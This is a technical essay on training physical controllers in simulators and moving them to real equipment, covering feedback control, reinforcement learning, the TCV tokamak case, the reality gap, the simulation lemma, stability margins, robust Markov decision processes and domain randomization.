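# Simulator fidelity and sim-to-real transfer for learned physical controllers

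## How a controller is trained in a simulator and moved to real equipment

Sim-to-real transfer means developing a controller in a computer simulation of a machine and then running it on the machine itself. Engineers have tested controllers on simulated equipment for decades. More recently, programs have begun to find the controller by trial and error over a very large number of simulated steps, and the result may run on the hardware with no further training. Researchers have done this with legged robots, robot hands, racing drones and the magnet coils of an experimental fusion device. No simulator behaves exactly as its machine does, so it is always somewhat uncertain whether a controller that scores well in simulation will work on the machine. This uncertainty matters most where a bad command could injure someone or wreck the equipment.

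### Feedback control

Control engineers call the system being controlled the plant, whether it is a plasma, a chiller, an aircraft or a robot arm. Sensors measure the plant, and actuators (motors, valves, heaters, magnet coils) act on it. The controller is the rule that turns sensor readings into commands for the actuators. A thermostat, for example, compares the room's temperature with the desired one, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. This loop is called feedback. It lets even a crude controller work well on a poorly understood plant, because errors show up in the measurements and the controller corrects them. But a correction that is too late or too strong can add to the error, which then oscillates or keeps growing.

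The most common controller in industry is the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller. Its output is the sum of three terms. The first is proportional to the present error. The second is proportional to the accumulated past error and removes a lingering offset. The third is proportional to the error's rate of change and damps overshoot. An engineer tunes the three gains, and the controller needs no model of the system it controls.

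The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) starts from a model, a set of linear equations that describe how the plant responds to commands. The designer chooses weights for squared deviations from the target and for squared control effort, then calculates the gains that minimize the weighted total.

Model predictive control (MPC) keeps using the model during operation. At every step, a computer predicts the plant's future behaviour and searches for the sequence of commands with the best predicted result within stated limits, such as those on temperature or force. It issues only the first command, then repeats the calculation with new measurements.

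### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning finds a controller by repeated trial. The usual mathematical description of the task is a Markov decision process, which has five parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities T(s, a, s′) that give the chance of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes early reward count for more than late reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, nowadays usually a neural network, and the aim is the policy with the largest expected return:

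J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Real sensors measure only part of a plant's state. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), therefore uses a partially observable version, which adds a model of the sensors and has the policy act on an estimate of the state built from past readings.

Training starts with a policy that acts almost at random. The program runs the policy in the simulator, adds up the rewards, adjusts the network's weights to make actions that did better than expected more likely, and runs it again. The designer sets the goal through the reward, which for a chiller might be energy saved minus a heavy penalty for every minute of overheating.

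Engineers could train a controller on the real equipment, but they rarely do. Most reinforcement learning algorithms need millions of interactions to produce a usable policy, according to *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025). A robot that takes fifty commands a second completes a million interactions in under six hours, but a cooling plant that takes one command every five minutes would need nine and a half years. The robot, however, is at risk of damage, because while its policy still acts at random it will collide, fall over or strain its motors. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, also cite the cost of expert time and of wear on expensive equipment. In a simulator, falls do no damage, resets are instant, and thousands of copies can run at once.

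### From simulator to plant

Plasma control in a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped vessel in which magnetic fields hold a hot plasma, shows the whole pipeline from simulator to real equipment. At the TCV tokamak in Lausanne, the conventional method computes coil currents in advance and adds separate PID loops for the plasma's position and current. Engineers have to redo much of this design whenever they want a new plasma shape. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) replaced these with a single neural network that commands all 19 coils.

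The team first built a simulator with enough physics to describe the plasma's shape and current, but fast enough to run many times. They added a model of the power supplies and sensors, including their delays, noise and voltage offsets. Estimating such properties from measurements of the real equipment is called system identification. Some plasma properties change between experiments, so the team varied them during training. This is a form of domain randomization, which trains one policy across many simulators with randomly chosen properties. When a simulated run entered a region where the team knew the simulator represented the plasma badly, the program stopped the run and penalized the policy. This is a sensible precaution, but it can only cover simulator faults that are already known.

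The team trained two networks. The critic, a large network used only during training, estimated future reward. The actor was the policy itself, and it had to be small because it would issue commands 10,000 times a second. After training, the team froze the actor's weights and compiled it into a program for the tokamak's control computer. Besides being convenient, freezing the weights keeps the policy from changing after it has been tested.

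Testing normally moves from low stakes to high. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, recommends offline checks, then trials in constrained surroundings at low speed without a payload, and only then normal operation. It also states that data used to fit a simulator cannot show that the fit is accurate, and that trials used to choose a policy cannot certify it. This rule is easy to break. The standard recipe in Aljalbout and colleagues ends with adjusting the simulator to the real results and training again, which is good engineering, but each pass turns test data into fitting data. A team that reports only its last round of trials should say how many rounds came before.

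The last step is to run the policy on the real equipment. At TCV, a classical controller formed each plasma and held it steady until a preset moment, 0.0872 seconds into the first demonstration, when the policy took over. The policy ran unchanged from the simulator, which is called zero-shot transfer, and it kept the plasma's current and shape within the team's tolerances. The period in which it was in command, called the takeover window, lasted about nine-tenths of a second. Other teams keep a classical controller running throughout and let the policy add a correction to that controller's commands. A policy used this way is called a residual policy.

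### Where simulator and plant differ

The reality gap is the difference between the simulator and the real equipment, together with the change in performance it causes. The simplest cause is a wrong parameter. If the simulated robot arm is lighter than the real one, the policy applies too little force and the real arm stops short of its target. An engineer can weigh the real arm and correct its mass in the simulator.

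Structural mismatch is worse because no choice of parameter values can repair it. *Physical AI* illustrates it with an imagined fleet of robots that open kitchen drawers. At one site the robot's pulls keep stalling, although the simulated robot opens the simulated drawer easily. Measurements with a force-sensing gripper reveal a soft-close damper and a catch that the simulated drawer lacks. A friction value fitted to the recorded pulls might have looked right at the speed of those pulls, but tests at other speeds and loads would reveal the error.

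Real sensors make errors that simulators tend to simplify. A depth camera may return nothing from a shiny surface, whereas many simulated cameras return the exact distance plus a little random noise. Actuators also have limits and delays. Most simulators let a motor deliver its torque instantly, but a real motor lags, and its maximum torque falls when the battery voltage drops. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a mismatch between simulated and real actuators can dominate a robot's behaviour even when everything else in the simulator is right. Real equipment is also exposed to disturbances that nobody modelled, such as a gust that hits a drone or grit on a factory floor.

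Their survey lists one more source, which is a problem for hazardous equipment. Teams put safety mechanisms, such as virtual walls, around a real robot but leave them out of the simulator, so the policy is then subject to interventions that were absent from training. The simulator should therefore include the safety layer, a separate mechanism that checks commands and can alter them or take over.

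Engineers can find out which cause is responsible by replaying the same recorded commands in the simulator and on the hardware and comparing the responses, or by comparing simulated and real sensor readings for matched states. A record of successes and failures is not enough to identify the cause.

### Why a learner finds the simulator's errors

Training favours behaviour that raises the score, whether it is a good manoeuvre or one that works only because of a fault in the simulator. When a policy relies on such a fault, researchers say that it "exploits" the simulator, though no intent is involved.

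The most vivid cases of controllers exploiting simulator errors come from evolutionary search, an older method that breeds high-scoring designs instead of adjusting a network's weights. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes several. In Karl Sims's experiments in the 1990s, simulated swimming creatures twitched small body parts so fast that numerical integration errors accumulated and drove them through the water at impossible speeds. In 1997, Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and the search quickly produced controllers with near-perfect scores. They applied forces that could have torn a real aircraft apart, but the forces were so large that the number overflowed and the simulator sometimes recorded zero force, and therefore no stress on the aircraft or pilot.

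Bugs of this kind are at least easy to recognize once somebody looks. A quieter effect needs no bug. Suppose ten controllers are equally good, each worth 100 points on the plant, and the simulator misjudges each by a random error of about 5 points, as often too low as too high. The best simulated score among the ten will average nearly 108. Picking the winner picks the luckiest error along with it. Muratore and colleagues call this the simulation optimization bias. If Ĵₙ(θ) is the average score of a policy with parameters θ over n randomly sampled simulators, and J(θ) is its expected score over the whole population of them, then

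E[ max Ĵₙ(θ) ] − max J(θ) ≥ 0

so the optimum found in simulation is, on average, too optimistic. Sampling more simulators shrinks the bias. But the result takes the real plant to be a member of the population, and structural mismatch puts it outside, where more samples do not help.

A textbook example that JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?* works through shows how little error it takes. Here s is the variable that engineers use to write a plant's dynamics as a fraction:

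P₁ = 100 / (s + 1)  and  P₂ = 100 / ((s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²)

The second plant is the first with two extra 25-millisecond lags, about what a slightly sluggish actuator might add. Their responses to the same sudden command look alike, and with some measurement noise it would be very hard to tell which plant produced the data. But when a feedback loop with a gain of 1 is closed around each plant, the first settles and the second goes unstable. Cutting the gain to 0.2 makes the second stable too.

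Suppose a controller is trained on P₁ but the real plant is P₂. On P₁ a higher gain always gives a faster response and never causes instability, so an optimizer rewarded for speed will keep raising the gain into the region where the real plant fails. An engineer tuning by hand would probably stop well short of that region, because engineers are trained to leave a margin for lags that the model omits. The engineer would also question a controller that twitched, and tries only a handful of designs with a few gains each, whereas a learner searches over thousands of weights. The difference is one of degree, because a program that tunes PID gains against a faulty simulator is open to the same bias, though it has fewer ways to go wrong.

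### Fidelity, transfer and trustworthiness

Fidelity is a property of the simulator: how closely it reproduces the plant in the respects that somebody measured. Transfer concerns one policy and how well it does on the plant after training in the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues keep the two apart by defining a performance gap for each policy,

G(π) = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

and they point out that a policy which tolerates the differences can transfer well from an imperfect simulator. The gap needs careful reading. A policy that crashes in the simulator and crashes on the plant has a gap of zero, so the real score has to stand next to it.

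High fidelity does not guarantee transfer either, because an average can hide important errors. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, observe that a model can be 99 per cent accurate on average and still fail on a single crucial transition, which an optimizer may return to repeatedly. The average also depends on how the equipment was operated when the data were collected. Logs from a cooling plant run by cautious operators contain few readings near its limits, so a simulator fitted to them may be excellent under the conditions those operators kept to but worthless if a new policy moves outside them.

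The strictest standard of simulator fidelity that Dann and colleagues consider requires whole simulated histories to be indistinguishable from real ones. Large systems cannot meet this standard, and it is partly irrelevant to control. For example, a simulator would fail for leaving out the static on a background television, even though the omission doesn't affect control. The loosest standard requires only that the best achievable score be the same in the simulator and on the plant, but two plants can have the same best score and need quite different policies. An intermediate standard requires every policy of interest to earn about the same score in both. This is close to what a user needs, but nobody can check it without trying policies on the plant.

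A controller is trustworthy when there are good grounds to expect that it will keep the plant within its limits in all the conditions it will meet, including rare ones. Successful transfer is only part of those grounds. If a policy completes a hundred trials without a failure, a true failure rate of almost 3 per cent is still compatible with that record at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, even if the trials were independent and typical of later use. That rate may be acceptable for a robot that sorts parcels, but on equipment that runs a thousand hazardous cycles a year it could mean about thirty failures annually.

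Several kinds of evidence bear on whether a controller trained in a simulator will work on real equipment. Proofs bound how much an inaccurate model can degrade performance, as long as their assumptions hold. Controlled experiments compare transfer methods: randomizing the simulator, making it more accurate, or adding a learned correction to a classical controller. Paired tests run the same policies in simulation and on hardware to measure how well simulated results predict real ones. In trials on fusion plasmas, cooling plants and aircraft, a policy controls working equipment, usually for a limited time and with a backup ready to take over. Reports of failures are also valuable, though surely incomplete. The rules of aviation, automotive and nuclear regulators are relevant too, because these regulators have to decide how much evidence is enough.

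## Theory: what a wrong model can cost

Theory offers two main ways to reason about a wrong simulator. A theorem in reinforcement learning uses the error in the simulator's predictions to bound the error in a policy's score. Control engineers calculate how much a plant can differ from its model before the feedback loop becomes unstable.

### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh (2002) introduced the theorem as the simulation lemma in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. They wanted to know how accurately a program must model its surroundings for a plan made in the model to be reliable. The simpler form used here comes from later papers.

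Take a plant and a simulator with the same states, actions and rewards, where each reward lies between 0 and 1. Fix one policy. Let T(s, s′) be the chance that the plant moves from state s to state s′ under that policy, and T̂(s, s′) the simulator's version. Suppose that in every state the two sets of chances differ by at most δ in total variation, which means that no event has a probability on the plant more than δ away from its probability in the simulator. Let V(s) be the policy's expected return from state s on the plant, and V̂(s) its return in the simulator. Each return equals the immediate reward plus γ times the average return from the next state. Subtracting one from the other gives

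V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ [T(s, s′) − T̂(s, s′)] V(s′) + γ Σ T̂(s, s′) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

The sum that contains T − T̂ is the damage from one wrong prediction. At most δ of the probability is in the wrong place, and returns lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so this sum is at most δ/(1−γ). The other sum is an average of the gaps at the next states, so it cannot exceed the largest gap anywhere, D. Therefore D ≤ γδ/(1−γ) + γD, and rearranging gives

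D ≤ γδ / (1−γ)²

With γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. If the simulator puts half a per cent of the probability on the wrong next states at each step (δ = 0.005), the policy's real and simulated returns can differ by up to 49.5.

When a policy is chosen in the simulator, the loss can be twice the simulator's error on a single policy. The simulator may underrate the plant's best policy by 49.5 points and overrate another by 49.5, so the chosen policy could be 99 points worse than the best. On a 100-point scale, this limit rules out almost no policies.

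Part of this pessimism comes from the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the derivation charges for a fresh δ of misplaced probability at every step, until the total exceeds all the probability there is. They track instead how much the real and simulated distributions still overlap after each step. When the rewards agree, their bound is

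D ≤ 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−δ))

which gives 33.1 instead of 49.5. Nobody can improve on it without further assumptions, because they also construct a case that reaches it. In engineering terms, imagine a pump that earns one point for every step it runs. The simulated pump never fails, while the real one has a 1-in-200 chance at each step of failing for good. The simulated return is 100 and the real one 66.9. So the worst case is a simulator that is right 99.5 per cent of the time and leaves out a rare, irreversible failure, which is a quite ordinary kind of omission.

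Both bounds grow with the horizon. With γ = 0.999, returns can reach 1,000. The older bound is then 4,995, which is meaningless because it exceeds the maximum return, and the tight bound is 833.

### Why the bound seldom certifies a controller

To use the lemma, an engineer needs δ, the largest error over all states and actions, including those that nobody has tried on the plant. Even for a single action in a single state, it would take about 600 repeats without a failure to rule out a failure chance of 0.005 at the 95 per cent confidence level. Kearns and Singh derived their formula to prove that the amount of data needed for the whole problem grows only polynomially with the problem's size. For a thousand states, a horizon of a hundred steps and a tolerated error of 10 points in 100, the formula gives on the order of 10²⁴ visits to each state, before constant factors.

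Total variation is also a poor measure of simulator error for machinery. Suppose a simulator without random noise predicts that an arm will stop at 30.0 degrees, and the real arm always stops at 30.1. The two outcomes never coincide, so δ is 1, just as it would be if the real arm stopped at 90. Noise helps only a little. If both outcomes vary with the same bell-shaped spread, a δ of 0.005 requires the simulator's average prediction to be within about an eightieth of a standard deviation of the real average. Lobel and Parr mention other bounds that account for how similar two outcomes are. These suit physical equipment better, but they require assumptions about how fast small differences grow.

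Solving the equation for the gap, instead of bounding it, shows where the looseness comes from. In lecture slides for a course at the University of Washington, Jamieson states the lemma as an exact identity, which for the returns used here reads

V − V̂ = γ (I − γT̂)⁻¹ (T − T̂) V

where I is the identity matrix. The factor (I − γT̂)⁻¹ counts how often the policy visits each state in the simulator, with later visits discounted. An error therefore matters only in states that the policy visits, and only if the confused outcomes differ in value. Suppose γ is 0.99 and δ is 0.005 as before, but the policy spends only 5 per cent of its time where the simulator is wrong, and the outcomes there differ by 10 points. The error in its return is then at most 0.25, instead of 49.5. This is probably closer to the situation of most policies that transfer well. But training changes which states the policy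 visits, and may lead it to those where the simulator is wrong.

### Why the winner's score is too high

Muratore and colleagues give a short argument for why the simulation optimization bias makes the winner of a search look better than it is. If every candidate is scored on the same random sample of simulators, the winner scores at least as high as the truly best policy, because that policy was also a candidate. Averaged over many such samples, the truly best policy gets its true score. The winner's average score is therefore at least the best true score, and it is higher if another candidate sometimes outscores the truly best policy by chance.

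Muratore and colleagues illustrate this with a catapult that is on either Mars or Venus. Its passenger does not know which, and wants the spring setting that gives the lowest throw on average. If the passenger chooses the setting using 30 random draws of the planet, the best one appears to give an average throw about 0.9 metres lower than any setting can really achieve.

They also turned the idea into a test for when to stop training. After training a candidate policy, their program trains several other policies, each on a fresh sample of simulators, and measures how much each one outperforms the candidate on the sample it was trained on. If the margin is large, the candidate has probably overfitted to its own sample, and the program restarts training with more simulators. This gives an approximate guarantee, but only for a plant drawn from the same population as the simulators.

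Their hardware results show why that condition matters. Policies trained on a single simulator with the manufacturer's parameter values solved both tasks in simulation. On the real equipment, they failed in 38 of 40 attempts to centre a ball on a tilting plate and in all 10 attempts to balance a pole on a cart. The team suspected that the plate failures came from a wrong friction value, an error that training on more varied simulators could cover. They blamed the cart failures on effects around a badly worn plastic gear, and their model did not include those effects at all.

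A simulator that is too inaccurate for direct transfer may still reduce training time on the real system. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2024) proves this for problems whose transition probabilities depend on a small number of underlying features. The simulator supplies policies that explore widely, and learning then continues on the real system with exponentially fewer trials than direct transfer or learning without a simulator would need. However, this method requires exploration on the real system, which operators of hazardous equipment want to avoid.

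### Stability margins

Control engineers usually use a stability margin to measure how wrong the model can be before the loop becomes unstable, and they can calculate it from the model alone. The gain margin is the factor by which the plant's response can strengthen or weaken before the loop becomes unstable. The phase margin is the extra lag, as an angle, that the loop can have before instability at its crossover frequency, where a signal returns from one pass around the loop at its original size. Dividing the phase margin (in radians) by the crossover frequency gives the delay margin, the extra delay that would destabilize the loop. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) recommends a delay margin of at least one sampling period, the time between two commands.

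The delay margin explains why, in the JuliaControl example, two extra 25-millisecond lags destabilized a loop with a gain of 1 but not one with a gain of 0.2. On the model without the lags, the delay margin is about 16 milliseconds at a gain of 1 and 81 milliseconds at a gain of 0.2. The two lags together act roughly like a 50-millisecond delay. An engineer with only the simpler model could have seen that the faster design would work only if the plant had almost no hidden lag.

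The same example also shows the opposite with a third plant, 100/(s − 1). Without feedback, its output keeps growing while that of 100/(s + 1) settles, so their responses to recorded commands would look completely different. With a feedback gain of 1, they both settle, at rates of 99 and 101 per second, and the difference would hardly affect a controller. *Control Theory Tutorial* therefore describes a measure of distance between plants that compares their behaviour inside a feedback loop. Replaying recorded commands is useful for finding faults in a simulator, but it can miss errors that matter under feedback and flag others that have little effect.

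### An unstable plant with a short delay

Consider a plant whose deviation x from its target grows by itself at a rate g = 100 per second, so that it nearly triples every 10 milliseconds. The controller pushes back in proportion to the deviation, with gain k, but its push arrives after a delay τ:

x′(t) = g·x(t) − k·x(t−τ)

In a simulator without delay, this becomes x′ = (g − k)x. The system is stable for any gain k above 100, and a higher k always makes it settle faster, so an optimizer rewarded for speed will again increase k.

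With a delay, the loop reaches the edge of stability when it can sustain an oscillation of constant size. Substituting an oscillation of frequency ω into the equation gives g = k cos(ωτ) and ω = k sin(ωτ). Squaring and adding these gives ω = √(k² − g²), and the longest tolerable delay follows:

τ_max = arccos(g/k) / √(k² − g²)

For k above g, the loop is stable if and only if τ is below this value (Hata and Matsunaga, 2022, *Stability switches in a linear differential equation with two delays*).

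| Gain k (per second) | Time constant without delay | Phase margin without delay | Longest tolerable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 20 ms | 48° | 7.5 ms |
| 200 | 10 ms | 60° | 6.0 ms |
| 254 | 6.5 ms | 67° | 5.0 ms |
| 500 | 2.5 ms | 78° | 2.8 ms |
| 1,000 | 1.1 ms | 84° | 1.5 ms |

If the real delay is 5 milliseconds, only gains between 100 and about 254 work. A gain of 500 is excellent in the delay-free simulator, but on the plant it causes an oscillation of about 50 cycles per second that grows almost sevenfold with each cycle. Within a tenth of a second, the deviation grows by a factor of more than ten thousand, unless something saturates or breaks first.

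The phase margin is misleading here because it improves as the gain rises, even though the tolerable delay shrinks. The delay shrinks because the crossover frequency rises faster than the phase margin. The textbook's rule that the delay margin should be at least one sampling period would not help either, since a controller that issues 10,000 commands a second would pass with a margin of 0.1 milliseconds. The engineer has to measure the delay on the actual equipment, as the team at the TCV tokamak had to model the delays of its power supplies.

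Retuning the gain cannot stabilize this plant when the delay is 10 milliseconds or more, because the tolerable delay approaches 10 milliseconds as k falls towards 100 but never reaches it. More elaborate controllers may tolerate somewhat more delay. But for any unstable plant, as *An analytic interpolation approach to stability margins with emphasis on time delay* (2019) recounts, there is a ceiling on the delay margin that a fixed linear controller can achieve. A stable plant has no such ceiling, because it stays stable with the controller switched off.

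### Optimal controllers without margins

The linear quadratic regulator is optimal for its model and also tolerates small errors in that model. When it can measure the plant's full state, it has a guaranteed phase margin of at least 60 degrees and remains stable even if the plant's gain falls by half. Real controllers usually have only a few noisy measurements. The standard extension, linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control, adds a Kalman filter, which uses the model to estimate the full state from those measurements.

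In 1977 it was still an open question whether the guarantee survived this step. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that LQG regulators have no guaranteed margins. Doyle constructed an unstable plant with two state variables for which the optimal controller's gain margin can be made arbitrarily small for both increases and decreases in gain. Lowering the penalty on control effort or assuming larger disturbances reduced the margin further, although engineers then thought both changes would make a design more robust. Similar examples exist for stable plants.

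A policy trained by reinforcement learning on noisy, partial measurements faces the same problem. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning*, tested this on a version of Doyle's plant. The optimal LQG controller became unstable if the plant's gain rose by 0.07 per cent. They then searched for a policy by gradient ascent from 30,000 random starting points, without using the LQG solution. The best policy came within about 8 per cent of the optimal cost, and a gain increase of 1.1 per cent was enough to destabilize it. They warn that with margins this small, manufacturing tolerances alone might make a policy trained on one robot unstable on another of the same type.

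The policy was fragile because the reward measured performance on one plant and did not include performance on slightly different ones. The simulator had no bug, and the search used exact values of the expected reward, so it had no sampling error to exploit. A high simulated score, even from a perfect optimizer, is therefore no evidence of a robustness margin. An engineer can test for a margin separately by adding gain errors and delays to the simulated loop until the policy fails. This works for neural networks as well as linear controllers.

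Venkataraman and Seiler recovered some of the margin by adding random perturbations to the plant's input during training, though this reduced performance somewhat. The designer still has to choose how large the perturbations should be, and therefore which differences between the model and the plant the policy should tolerate. Robust Markov decision processes make that choice explicit by optimizing for the worst-case plant in a stated set.

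## Theory: planning for a set of possible plants

A robust Markov decision process has the states, actions, rewards and discount factor of an ordinary one, but a whole set of transition probabilities in place of a single estimate. Each member of this uncertainty set, 𝒫, is a plant that the designer considers possible. The goal is the policy with the best return on its worst plant:

max over π of [ min over P in 𝒫 of J(π, P) ]

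where J(π, P) is the expected discounted return of policy π on plant P. The idea dates from the 1970s. The modern theory comes from Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*.

### The robust Bellman equation

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the best return from a state equals the immediate reward plus the discounted best return from the next state, for the best choice of action. This is the Bellman equation. The robust version adds a minimum:

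V(s) = maxₐ { R(s, a) + γ min Σ p(s′) V(s′) }

The minimum is taken over 𝒫(s, a), the set of possible next-state probabilities p after action a in state s. Researchers imagine an opponent, called nature, who sees the policy and then picks the probabilities that give this minimum.

A computer solves the equation by substituting any guess for V into the right-hand side, using the result as the next guess, and repeating. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, their averages over the next states also differ by at most d. Taking the minimum and maximum cannot increase this bound, and discounting reduces it to γd. Each round therefore multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so all starting guesses converge to the same answer.

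The equation gives the true worst-case return only if the set is rectangular, meaning that the plant's behavior at one state and action does not restrict its possible behavior at any other. The worst case of a whole run is then the worst next step followed by the worst continuation, which is what the equation computes. If the set is not rectangular, the equation may combine the worst features of several plants into one that is not in the set, making the result too pessimistic.

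### A plant that can trip

Consider a process that, like the pump in the simulation-lemma example, earns a reward at every step until it stops for good, in this case through a protective trip. A setting that pays r per step and trips with probability p is worth

V = r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

The aggressive setting earns a reward of 1 per step and has an estimated trip probability of 0.01, though the true probability could be as high as 0.05. The cautious setting earns 0.7 per step, with an estimated trip probability of 0.005 and a worst case of 0.01. With γ = 0.99 and the estimated probabilities, the expected return is 50.3 for the aggressive setting and 46.8 for the cautious one, so an ordinary optimizer chooses the aggressive setting. In the worst case the returns are 16.8 and 35.2, so a robust optimizer chooses the cautious setting. This choice reduces the return by about 7 per cent if the estimates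 are right and more than doubles it if the worst case is true.

When the robust equation is iterated from V = 0, the aggressive setting is better for the first ten rounds, because V after n rounds is the best worst-case return over n steps, and a trip loses little return when few steps remain. From the eleventh round, the cautious setting is better. After about 290 rounds, V is within 0.1 of its final value.

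### When the uncertainties are linked

Physical uncertainties are rarely rectangular. A worn bearing adds friction in every state at once, but a rectangular set also includes plants whose friction is high at one joint angle and low at the next.

An example adapted from *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows how much the guaranteed return depends on the uncertainty set. At every second step, an operator opens one of two valves. One gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing, but the operator doesn't know which is which. With γ = 0.99, an operator who knew the right valve would collect 49.7. If the uncertainty set treats each valve separately, it includes a plant in which neither valve gives a reward, so the guaranteed return is zero. If exactly one valve is good at each visit but the good valve may change between visits, choosing at random guarantees 24.9. If the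 good valve never changes, the operator can try one at random, learn from the reward which is good, and open that one from then on, which guarantees 49.3.

Iyengar's sets are (s,a)-rectangular, meaning they treat each action separately. The looser s-rectangular sets can link the actions within one state but not across states. Problems with these sets can still be solved by iteration, although the best policy may have to randomize, as it does with the swapping valves. Iyengar also recognized that real plants often have fixed but unknown probabilities, while his rectangular model lets them change at every visit to a state. He proved that this makes no difference to the worst-case return of a policy without memory, although it can make a large difference for a policy with memory.

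Without rectangularity, even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be intractable. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2013) that this problem is NP-hard for general sets, as Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann recount in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026). NP-hard means that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time.

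Grand-Clément gives a short proof based on a well-known NP-hard question: can a traveller on a given road map visit every town exactly once and return to the start? The n towns become states, the roads become permitted transitions, and each visit to the starting town earns a reward of 1. The worst-case transition probabilities keep the traveller away from the start for as long as possible, subject to a condition that links the states: the probabilities of the transitions into each town must also add up to 1. The return cannot be lower than 1/(1 − γⁿ), and it reaches that bound only if a complete tour exists. Anyone who could compute the worst-case return could therefore tell whether there is such a tour.

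*Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li, 2025) shows that finding the best policy that uses neither memory nor randomization is NP-hard even with two possible plants. *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) shows that the two kinds of rectangularity are essentially the only structures that allow step-by-step solution for all rewards. So a designer usually has to accept a set that is too large, restrict the problem further, or settle for an approximate solution.

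### Averages, tails and adversaries

Domain randomization normally maximizes the average return over the set of plants rather than the worst-case return. A tail-risk objective, usually conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average return over the worst fraction α of plants. It equals the ordinary average when α = 1 and approaches the worst case as α shrinks.

Suppose that one in ten of the plants in the trip example has the worst-case trip probabilities and the rest have the estimated ones. The objectives then score the two settings as follows:

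| Objective | Aggressive | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Return on the estimated plant | 50.3 | 46.8 |
| Average over all plants | 46.9 | 45.7 |
| Average over the worst half | 43.6 | 44.5 |
| Return on the worst plant | 16.8 | 35.2 |

The aggressive setting has the better average result unless more than about 16 per cent of the plants are bad. Choosing by the average would be reasonable for a company that runs hundreds of cheap machines and can replace those that trip. But the operator of a single hazardous plant has only one of the ten possible plants, so good results on the other nine would not make up for a failure.

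Adversarial training uses a learned adversary to search for bad cases, instead of listing plants in advance. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017), the adversary is a second network that applies forces to chosen points of a simulated robot, such as its feet, and earns the negative of the policy's reward. The two networks train in turn, each frozen while the other learns. The limit on the adversary's force plays a role similar to α, because more force means training on worse cases. Too much force makes learning unstable, and an extreme adversary can make the task impossible.

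Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with an adversary and compared them with policies trained without one, doing all the tests in simulation. On four locomotion tasks, the adversarially trained policies earned a higher average reward even when nothing disturbed the robot. The best of them beat the best policy trained without an adversary by about 7 per cent on a running robot and 8 per cent on a walking one, but did about 1 per cent worse on a swimmer and a hopper. When the team changed the robots' mass or friction after training, the adversarially trained policies generally kept more of their reward.

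The method assumes that an extra force can stand in for a modelling error. This is plausible for friction, but it can fail badly for delay. For example, if the unstable plant with growth rate g = 100 per second and feedback gain k is simulated without delay, an adversary pushing with a force of at most W can sustain a deviation of at most W/(k − g). Raising the gain from 200 to 500 cuts that deviation to a quarter, so adversarial training would favour the higher gain. But with a real delay of 5 milliseconds, the loop is stable at a gain of 200 and unstable at 500.

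The alternating training procedure can also be unstable and fail to converge, even on simple linear problems with quadratic costs, according to later work reviewed in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026).

### Why domain randomization can work

In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) proved that a policy's average performance over many plants can be enough to trust it on one of them. They treat the simulator as a set of M possible plants. At the start of each training run, the program draws one plant at random and keeps it for all H steps. The policy does not receive the plant's identity, but it can use everything it has observed so far. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between the policy's return on the real plant and that of the best policy designed for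 that plant.

The theory assumes that the real plant belongs to the set and that training finds the policy with the best average. It also requires that, on every plant in the set, some policy can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average.

Suppose some policy, however impractical, loses at most C on each of the M plants in the set. The policy with the lowest average loss then also averages at most C, so its losses over all M plants add up to at most MC. Because no loss can be negative, its loss on any one plant, including the real one, is at most MC.

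It remains to find a policy with a small C, and this is where memory comes in. If the plants are clearly distinguishable, a policy can visit the states where they behave differently, work out which plant it is on, and then act optimally. Suppose that any two plants differ by at least δ in their next-state probabilities for some state and action, and let S be the number of states. Then

Gap = O( D M³ log(MH) log²(SMH/δ) / δ⁴ )

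which grows very slowly with H. When some plants are nearly indistinguishable, the bound is

Gap = O( D √(M³ H log(MH)) )

The loss per step still tends to zero as the run gets longer. Chen and colleagues also show that every policy has a gap of at least order √(DMH) on some such set. A policy without memory cannot identify its plant, and in the worst case its loss per step does not shrink.

*Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) constructs sets of linear plants for which no fixed linear feedback on the present state stabilizes every plant, but one linear controller that also uses recent history does. Memory complicates testing because the policy's behaviour depends on what it has observed, even when its weights are frozen. Tests should therefore include misleading or unusual histories.

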